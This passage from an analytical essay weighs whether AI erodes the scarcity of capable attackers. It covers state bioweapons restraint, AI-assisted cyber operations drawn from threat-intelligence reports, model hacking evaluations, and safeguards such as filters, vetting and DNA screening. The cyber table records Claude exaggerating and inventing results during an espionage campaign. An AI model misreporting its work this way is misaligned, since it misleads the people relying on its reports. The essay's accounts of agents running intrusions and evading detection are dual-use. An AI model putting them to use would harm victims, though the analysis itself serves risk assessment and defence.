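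In the third case, a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how viruses related to smallpox disable the immune system, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude for computational work on venoms and toxins, and mostly described the work as medical. One of them, working for a national research programme, told Claude to keep progress reports vague about the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins.

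Evading a regional restriction is weak evidence of bad intent, because scientists in excluded countries have to do it to use Claude for anything. The deliberate vagueness is more suspicious, but people also keep defensive or unpublished work secret. The cases also don't indicate how common such research is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that an attack is imminent.

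The cases involving these scientists are harder to classify than the cyber cases in the same report, many of which involved plain theft or extortion. The scientists had much of the skill of a capable malicious actor, but nobody outside their institutions knows what they or their employers wanted. The scientists themselves may not fully know their employers' aims. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers in a weapons programme, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The state as a whole was a capable malicious actor because its leaders had the intent and employed people with the skill, even though hardly any of those scientists might have met the description individually.

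A scientist can also be reckless without being malicious. Someone might make a virus more dangerous to prepare a vaccine, and then let it escape. That would be an accident rather than misuse, so the scarcity argument does not strictly apply to it. But the risk of such accidents limits how reassuring the argument can be, because they can happen however few people want to kill on a mass scale.

### Why states have mostly held back

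Governments have more money, staff and equipment than any terrorist, yet they have rarely used biological weapons. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since 1900. The number active at once peaked at no more than ten, in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War.

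One reason for this restraint is that biological weapons are hard to control. Sandbrink writes that the United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq probably held back because it doubted that its weapons would work and feared retaliation. Pandemic pathogens are even harder to control. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in an NTI essay collection (2024) that such pathogens are useless for both attack and deterrence because nobody can contain them.

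Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975. But the Soviet Union ran by far the largest programme in history while a party to the treaty. Cross and Carus think the weapons' limited usefulness has mattered more than the ban, since states readily give up weapons they do not value.

Cross and Carus see little sign that AI or biotechnology is changing this. Despite enormous advances in biology, the number of known state bioweapons programmes is historically low. In April 2025, the US government listed offensive programmes in Russia and North Korea, and had concerns about Iran and China. But Cross and Carus write that intelligence services are largely unable to detect small covert programmes, and that the United States grossly underestimated the Soviet one. If so, the lack of a visible increase is weak evidence that the number of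 programmes has not grown.

AI could affect each reason for restraint differently. Sandbrink suggests that design tools might make biological weapons more predictable and easier to aim at a particular area or population, which would weaken the strongest military objection to them. A weapon that worked as intended might kill fewer people than a pandemic, but governments would be more willing to use it. But Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane warn in NTI's collection that an attack meant to be targeted could spread much further. A general who trusted a computer's prediction about an agent that had never been tested outside a lab might cause a catastrophe unintentionally.

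Fear of retaliation deters a government only if it expects others to find out what it did. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. If AI did more of the research, a programme could employ fewer people and would be easier to hide. But scientists who use a company's model may reveal their work to that company, as the user who wrote the vague progress reports did. A government can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

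The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons whether or not AI helped to make them, but AI may make compliance harder to judge. According to Yassif and her co-authors, the convention has an annual budget of $1.5 million, three full-time staff and no system for verifying compliance. The Washington Times (2025) reported a State Department finding that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications. That is an accusation by a rival government, and such research can be defensive. Even so, suspicion may lead a government to start its own weapons programme, a motive that Yassif and her co-authors list. Cross and Carus reply that years of Russian allegations about American laboratories have not led any country to do so, as far as anyone knows. They expect states to use biological weapons mainly for assassination, sabotage and damage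 to crops, most of which would fall well short of a catastrophe.

### Deterring a state and deterring one person

A government that starts an epidemic risks its territory, its economy and its hold on power. A lone actor who expects to die, or never to be identified, has much less to fear from punishment. Yassif and her co-authors therefore recommend discouraging states by making bioweapons less worthwhile to pursue, and stopping non-state actors by denying them materials, equipment and expertise.

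The prospect of failure may still deter a lone actor. If people are more likely to attempt an attack when they think it will work, AI weakens this deterrent. AI has less effect on a government that already believes it could make a weapon but sees no use for one.

A state's restraint also does not guarantee restraint by everyone who works for it. Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, worked in a defensive programme. If more governments use AI to study dangerous pathogens, more people will have the skill and access to attack on their own, even if all those governments keep to the treaty.

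### Skilled users or novices

Many of the biosecurity experts who worry more about skilled people than about novices do so because skilled people are more likely to succeed. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with university training in biology may also gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers, and that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Transformer reported that when Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement.

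States and well-funded groups may gain least from AI in relative terms because they are already highly capable. But Chan and colleagues point out that a small improvement can matter more in absolute terms when an organisation also has specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Suppose AI raises a state programme's chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent and a novice's from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the state's by a sixth, but the state gains ten percentage points while the novice gains 0.9.

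The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. In the passage Transformer quotes, Amodei worries about a potentially large number of "malicious (but otherwise average) people" who could rent a powerful AI, though he adds that it might also help experts cause even greater destruction. Many national security experts also worry about less skilled attackers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two or three years. They saw the main threat as AI making bioweapons easier to develop for less skilled actors and states. This answer combines two groups with very different resources and reasons for restraint.

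On Righetti's figures, which side is right about lone actors depends on how much deadlier attacks by people with a biology doctorate would be. In his AI case, people without a biology doctorate account for about 4.7 times as many expected capable attackers as those with one. He assumes that a successful attack kills the same number of people whoever carries it out. If attacks by people with doctorates killed more than about 4.7 times as many on average, those people would account for most of the expected deaths.

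Design tools could conceivably create a gap of that size, but nobody has measured it. The gap would also depend on AI agents remaining poor at deciding what to design. If they became good at that too, a novice's attack could be as deadly as an expert's, and the number of novices would matter more.

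## Cyber attacks, where willing attackers are common

Computer crime offers a real-world test of one step in the reply to the scarcity argument, the claim that AI supplies skill to people who have the intent but lack the ability. Computer crime is profitable, people attempt it constantly, and security firms, governments and AI developers record many of the results. Attempts to start an epidemic are too rare for anyone to measure how often AI helps them succeed.

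But most of these people want money or secrets. Someone who steals a company's customer records doesn't usually want to kill anyone, so most cyber criminals are not capable malicious actors in the sense used here, no matter how skilled they become. Their crimes are good evidence of what happens when willing people gain skill, but poor evidence of how many people want a catastrophe.

### Skills that criminals could already rent

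To break into a network, an attacker needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in the victim's software. To use a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Someone then has to navigate the unfamiliar network and reach the valuable data before anyone notices. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic writes that shortages of working exploits and of skilled operators to use them have historically limited cyber operations.

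Criminals were already getting around both shortages before AI. Developers of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, have for years leased it to other criminals for a fee or a share of the ransom. Other specialists break into networks and sell the access. A person with little skill could buy most of an attack if they had the money and could find an honest seller. Aum Shinrikyo was far richer than most hackers, but it had no such market and could not recruit a chemical engineer.

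Even before AI, a criminal could buy ransomware without being able to write it, but somebody in the market still needed that skill. In one case, AI let the seller do without it too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller did not seem able to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet Anthropic's analysts judged the software capable.

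Anthropic found something similar among North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money for their government. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which probably limited how many it could deploy. The workers Anthropic observed could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude, but they passed technical interviews and kept engineering jobs. This is fraud rather than hacking, but it is a clear example of AI weakening a limit set by training.

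### Eight operations

The table describes eight operations from 2025 and 2026. The first is from Anthropic's August 2025 report, and the second is from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The third is from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, of attacks on firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The other five are from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

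| Operation | Operator | AI's share of the work | Targets | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | One criminal with some methods of their own | Ran the intrusions, chose what to steal, set the ransoms | At least 17 organisations in a month | First attempts to hide malicious software from security tools |
| Espionage, September 2025 | Well-resourced Chinese state group | 80 to 90% of the tactical work | About 30, with a handful of break-ins | Claude exaggerated some results and invented others |
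| Firewalls, January to February 2026 | One person or a small group, low to medium skill | Planning, writing tools, supplying commands | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Almost everything beyond the simplest attacks |
| Political hacking, spring 2026 | One French speaker | Wrote the tools and ran much of the search for weaknesses | 42, with access to at least 14 | Up to 28 targets kept the attacker out |
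| Data theft and extortion, 2026 | Loosely linked criminals | Nearly all the work in one breach | That breach exposed data from about 200 organisations | One operator exposed their own servers |
| Espionage, 2026 | Experienced group linked to the Russian state | Work at every stage, while people chose the targets | More than 20 organisations | Security products detected some of its malicious software |
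| Espionage and research on software flaws, 2026 | Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Searched for flaws and wrote exploits around the clock | About 50 organisations | Anthropic describes successes against only three |
| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | Russian-speaking criminal | Ran attacks with little supervision | About 30 companies in four days | Every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model |

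The operator who attacked the firewalls is the nearest equivalent to the novices in the biology trials. This person or group did not need to exploit a new flaw in the devices, because the victims had weak passwords and other basic security lapses. The operator then stole complete databases of login details from several organisations. The operator's notes, however, record repeated failures against better-protected targets. AI supplied technically accurate commands, but the operator could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan. The operator also left the plans and the victims' data on a publicly accessible server, which is how Amazon learned so much about the campaign.

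Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had a comparable problem when a model gave them the wrong plan for joining DNA. But unlike them, the hacker could switch to an easier target. When a network was well defended, the hacker moved on to a weaker one, and there were always more among the thousands of potential victims. AI helped the hacker attack many networks but did little to help break into the well-defended ones.

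AI gave other operators labour more than skill. In OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said of the August 2025 extortion case that one skilled person with AI agents could now do work that might once have needed "a team of sophisticated actors". The two undergraduates were not beginners either. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their group's system found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

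The share of the work that AI did is a poor guide to how much skill the operator needed. In one example from the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything, and that review may have required more expertise than the work Claude did.

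By 2026, AI agents ran some operations for hours or days with very little supervision. People still usually chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

Anthropic concludes that state groups and criminals now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. The firewall case is evidence that this is overstated, since that operator had similar help and could not get past competent defences. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable and sees only what people do with Claude. Its report is unlikely to include clumsy users who achieved nothing or careful users whom Anthropic never caught.

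Even if these objections are right, individuals and small groups have used AI to attack dozens or hundreds of victims in campaigns that would previously have needed a team. The scarcity argument is about the number of attackers, but AI can also increase the number of attacks each of them makes. Righetti's model of bioterrorism counts people who start a serious attempt and does not allow for one person running hundreds at once.

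### What stronger models can do

None of the hackers in Anthropic's September report used the company's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable class. Anthropic initially restricted the first of these, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

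The institute had also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

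A 30 per cent success rate is more useful to a hacker than to someone making a biological virus, because the hacker can try again cheaply. Ten independent attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A long run of the same simulation with Anthropic's earlier Opus models cost about $85 at list prices.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and because the model started with access to the network. An attacker who sets off an alarm at a real company may not get a second attempt. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the tests cannot show whether it could break into a well-defended one.

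In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process, so the tests were no longer hard enough to measure its ability.

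AI has not advanced equally in every cyber skill. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months). The gain in finding flaws was less clear.

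The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations rose to 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, but spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one, in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Earlier models may therefore have already been good at finding flaws. More recently, AI has become able to turn many more of those flaws into working attacks, which eases the first of the two shortages Anthropic describes.

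AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether they will make as large a jump as Mythos Preview did.

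In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. If that reading is right, the agencies have given up on keeping hacking skill scarce.

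### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which somebody used AI or probably did. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack itself, instead of only assisting a person, in none of those listed for 2024, 13 of those for 2025 and 79 of those for 2026.

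Part of this increase may come from greater interest in the subject, since the site counts what people reported, not what happened. Only 57 of its 289 entries cite two or more independent publishers. Greater interest doesn't explain the shift from assistance to action as easily, although journalists and security firms may prefer to write about the most autonomous cases. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* doesn't show how many of the attackers needed AI, because "linked to" could cover anything from polishing an email to running the whole attack.

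The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed cyber attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), none caused serious disruption, but the authorities expected more attacks.

Microsoft investigated an intrusion at an internet provider in which an attacker using an AI hacking tool reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Defenders who rely on a person to read an alert and decide what to do would struggle to respond in that time.

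Criminals have also used AI for familiar moneymaking crimes. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that gave AI agents stolen login details and let them move through victims' networks. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) describes another group that used AI to automate attacks on schools. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a warning from India's national cybersecurity agency about AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms.

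Wilson (2026), in *The AI cyber threat is already here*, writes that the number of cyber attacks, with or without AI, has reached a record. His examples from 2026 include attacks on supermarket freezers in Europe and on the control systems of American water utilities, a break-in at the FBI, and the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest robbery in history. Even that theft is only about a sixteenth of the MIT FutureTech study's threshold for a catastrophe, which is $100 billion in damage. Robert Lee, who heads the security firm Dragos, told Wilson that the situation is not as bad as the worst that people have imagined but is more serious than the public generally knows.

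### Why so many attackers have not caused a catastrophe

Most attackers would gain nothing from a catastrophe. An extortionist needs a victim who is still in business and able to pay. In the August 2025 case, Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Data thieves need buyers for what they steal, and spies want to remain unnoticed. One Chinese group in Anthropic's August report spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets and appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers and government databases. Anthropic thinks the group was collecting intelligence, which would have been harder if the systems had stopped working.

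In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year even though so many are badly protected. They answered that an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average across all its targets, including those where it fails. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth.

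If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and then yields *v*, the attacker profits on average only when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 yields $5,000. The average return is $5, so an attack that costs $10 per target loses money, and criminals have no financial reason to try it, even though some targets would be easy victims. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the same attack earns an average of $4 per target and is worth trying on everybody. Attacks of this kind could therefore go from almost none to millions without any change in the number of criminals or their intentions.

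Anthropic similarly argues that AI reduces attackers' costs but leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become attractive. On this account, AI leads first to many more crimes of the usual size. That fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well, but it is reassuring only about attackers who need to make a profit. The political hacker in the table, who did not need to, combined stolen records with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks to build a search engine in which anyone could look up people linked to a political movement.

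States do not need to make a profit either, and one of them carried out what is probably the most destructive cyber attack so far. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a self-spreading program aimed at Ukraine. It wrecked computers at companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A program that spreads by itself, like a contagious disease, may do far more harm than the attacker intended. But even this attack, by a skilled government, fell well short of a catastrophe in money or lives.

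Killing tens of thousands of people with a cyber attack would probably require cutting off power, water or medical care to a large area for weeks. After breaking into a utility, the attacker must understand the machinery, get past safety systems designed for accidents, and do all this at many sites before anyone reacts. People can also repair the damage. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

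This obstacle is largely one of skill, so AI may reduce it as it has reduced others. One early sign is that Mythos Preview completed the simulation with industrial control systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports further research that suggests the same. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) had already described a wave of attacks on power and water utilities in August. But reaching a plant's controls in a simulation does not show that a model can cause damage that takes weeks to repair.

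Some attackers may already have had more power to do harm than they used. In one breach described in Anthropic's September report, criminals claimed they could remotely control the current in an energy company's electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The claim may have been a bluff to raise the ransom. If it was true, their aims, rather than their abilities, limited the harm they did.

Defenders have the same tools and some advantages over attackers, because they can examine their own systems openly, with full access and without rushing. In a two-week trial, AISI used AI models to search a test version of its own research platform and fixed several real problems, one of which would have let intruders impersonate other users. Epoch AI's review cites a larger example from Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview. By the company's account, the latest models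 did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the repair. A software company may do that in days, while a small water utility may run old equipment for decades. Attackers also benefit from automation. The Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and revise it until the products could not detect it. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had access to a model like Mythos Preview, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. AI may therefore help well-run organisations but leave poorly protected ones, including many that provide essential services, worse off than before.

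These explanations overlap, and it is unclear from the record how much each contributes. Still, the world has had many skilled hackers for decades, including many criminals, without a catastrophe. This is some evidence that a shortage of skill is not the only thing that keeps disasters rare. The evidence would be stronger if a skilled person could easily cause a catastrophe by computer, but that does not seem easy.

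### What carries over to biology

The clearest lesson for biology is that willing people adopt useful tools quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a state group's system for running attacks largely through AI agents. By September 2026, it had found similar systems among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download public versions of the software. The digital part of a biological attack, such as planning or running design tools, could spread the same way. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that state-backed hackers are also gaining speed and scale from AI, so stronger groups are improving even as skill spreads to weaker ones.

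The high success rates in cyber attacks do not carry over to biological ones. In a cyber attack, AI can do the work as well as explain it, and the attacker can usually see within seconds whether a step has worked. A person growing a virus has to do the work by hand, may wait days for a result and may misread it. The firewall attacker could fail against most networks and still compromise 600 devices. Being able to try many targets is of almost no use to someone making a virus, because they need one long project to succeed and cannot skip the hard part, although they might choose an easier weapon instead.

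The lack of a catastrophe from cyber attacks is even weaker evidence about biological attacks. Most cyber attacks are survivable because the attackers want money, a motive that wouldn't restrain someone who wants mass death. Engineers can restore a power supply or a database, but deaths are irreversible. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days of finding a flaw, while developing, making and administering a vaccine takes months at best. A contagious virus would keep spreading in the meantime without further effort from the attacker.

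The large number of cyber criminals doesn't imply that many people would use disease as a weapon if they could. A ransomware gang has little to gain from an epidemic that might infect its own members. Cyber crime shows that AI can help people who lack skill when many already want to attack. In biology, even if AI completely removed the shortage of skill, the number of attacks would still depend on what share of people intend to carry one out, which nobody has measured well.

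## Whether safeguards can keep capable attackers scarce

Governments have no reliable way to change how many people want mass death, but they and AI companies can restrict what those people can get. So even if AI removes the skill barrier, other barriers might replace it. On this view, capable malicious actors will stay rare only as long as governments and companies maintain such barriers, so the scarcity argument depends on policy.

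As roughly estimated from Righetti's model, safeguards would have to stop about seven in eight of the attackers who would otherwise succeed to bring the annual chance of an epidemic in his AI case (1.4 per cent) back down to the baseline (0.17 per cent). Several safeguards could achieve this together. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that he believes in the "Swiss cheese model", in which several imperfect layers cover one another's holes. Two layers that each stopped 65 per cent of attackers would be enough if they were independent, but they would stop fewer if the patient, careful people who get past one also tend to get past the other.

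### What each safeguard restricts

To restrict the advice attackers can get, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run separate filters over conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic protected its most capable models with real-time filters, payments to outsiders who reported weaknesses, and controls against model theft. It manually vetted anyone who wanted an exemption from the filters. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, had little protection beyond harmlessness training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

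Monitoring also creates a record. A person can read a textbook without anyone noticing, but an AI company may notice a suspicious series of questions, as Anthropic did with the scientists whose accounts it banned. However, an attacker needs to know many of the same things as a biology student, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the student too.

Vetted access restricts who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had a similar tool. By November, it was selling the same underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. The Nuclear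 Threat Initiative has recommended similar tiers for biological design tools, according to Transformer.

Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but not whether they intend harm. Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, worked on anthrax for the US Army and would probably have passed almost any vetting scheme. Vetted access therefore does much more to keep novices from gaining skill than to restrain people who already have it.

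DNA screening restricts access to the materials for an attack. A supplier compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. In 2017, scientists made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. They had a legitimate purpose, but their success showed why it matters who can buy such DNA. Screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

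The remaining safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) recommended this, along with testing before release and universal DNA screening. David Manheim told Transformer that developers should consider excluding the microbiology of infectious diseases. He accepts that this would make the models less useful for some research, but thinks it would "make them very hard to misuse". It is unclear how long that would remain true, because a model that reasons well about general biology may work out some of what its developer left out.

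### Thresholds for novices and experts

AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs by comparing its abilities with thresholds set in advance. Anthropic's February 2026 report, written under the third version of its safety policy, distinguishes two biological and chemical threats: individuals or small groups with limited resources using AI to obtain known weapons, and better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing, using it to create new weapons that do far more damage than Covid-19 did. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly rates a model's capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help novices make known weapons, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

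The scarcity argument is built into this division. Until a model can help novices, the developer relies largely on most people's lack of skill to prevent attacks. Once it can, the developer adds filters and vetting to replace that barrier. The threshold for experts concerns how much more harm each of the few people who are already skilled could do with the model's help.

In February, Anthropic listed all the safeguards described above for known weapons, but for new weapons it listed only continued monitoring of what its models could do. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons, and described filters as a possible later step. Yet it rated the risk from new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, which is slightly higher than its rating for known weapons. The existing filters probably hinder experts too, since they respond to the request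 and not to the person's qualifications.

In September, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background, so it can no longer rely on novices' ignorance. If it still considers the risk low, the reason must be its safeguards, the remaining practical obstacles or how few people intend to attack.

Sørensen argues in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that developers have built their safeguards around novices because novices are the easiest case to test. She draws on a Danish government threat assessment from June 2026, which found that AI gives people without professional training only a limited advantage but competent people a significant one. A trained scientist asks ordinary questions about proteins and purification that don't reveal what the work is for. The assessment estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a virology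 doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses.

She describes the gap fairly, but that doesn't mean developers have chosen the wrong priority. In Righetti's AI case, people without a biology doctorate make up more than 80 per cent of the expected attackers, so safeguards aimed at novices address most of the risk that AI adds. They do less about the risk that already existed. Sørensen favours addressing that risk with checks throughout a project, such as licences, screened purchases and police attention, over refusing any single question. Denmark already requires researchers who develop certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses to ask the authorities whether they need a licence.

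### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

Screening began as self-regulation. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. In 2024, the US government required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen. But a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

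The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The software's operators must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

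The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. That is a serious gap, because Righetti's lone actor would probably not have federal funding. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the rules would lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled lone actor to obtain dangerous DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States.

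Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would have the Commerce Department write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version soon after it convenes.

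The European Union has no law in force that requires screening of products such as synthetic DNA in every member state. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules differ or do not exist. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the proposal mainly as a way to make European health biotechnology more competitive, but the proposal also contains safeguards against misuse. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. BILL's tracking page, *European Biotech Act*, lists no later step and shows the European Parliament still preparing its first-reading position.

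In October 2024 the United Kingdom published guidance asking suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders and customers. The guidance is voluntary, and the country does not seem to have made screening a legal duty since. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), which discusses British, European and New Zealand initiatives alongside the American one, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

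### What forecasters expected safeguards to achieve

The best-known estimate of what safeguards could achieve comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), the survey that Righetti used for several of his factors. Bridget Williams and her colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. The table gives the experts' median answers.

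| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent, and safeguards lower it to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine tenths of the increase. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 47 per cent with AI and no safeguards, 18 per cent with safeguards, and 14 per cent at the baseline.

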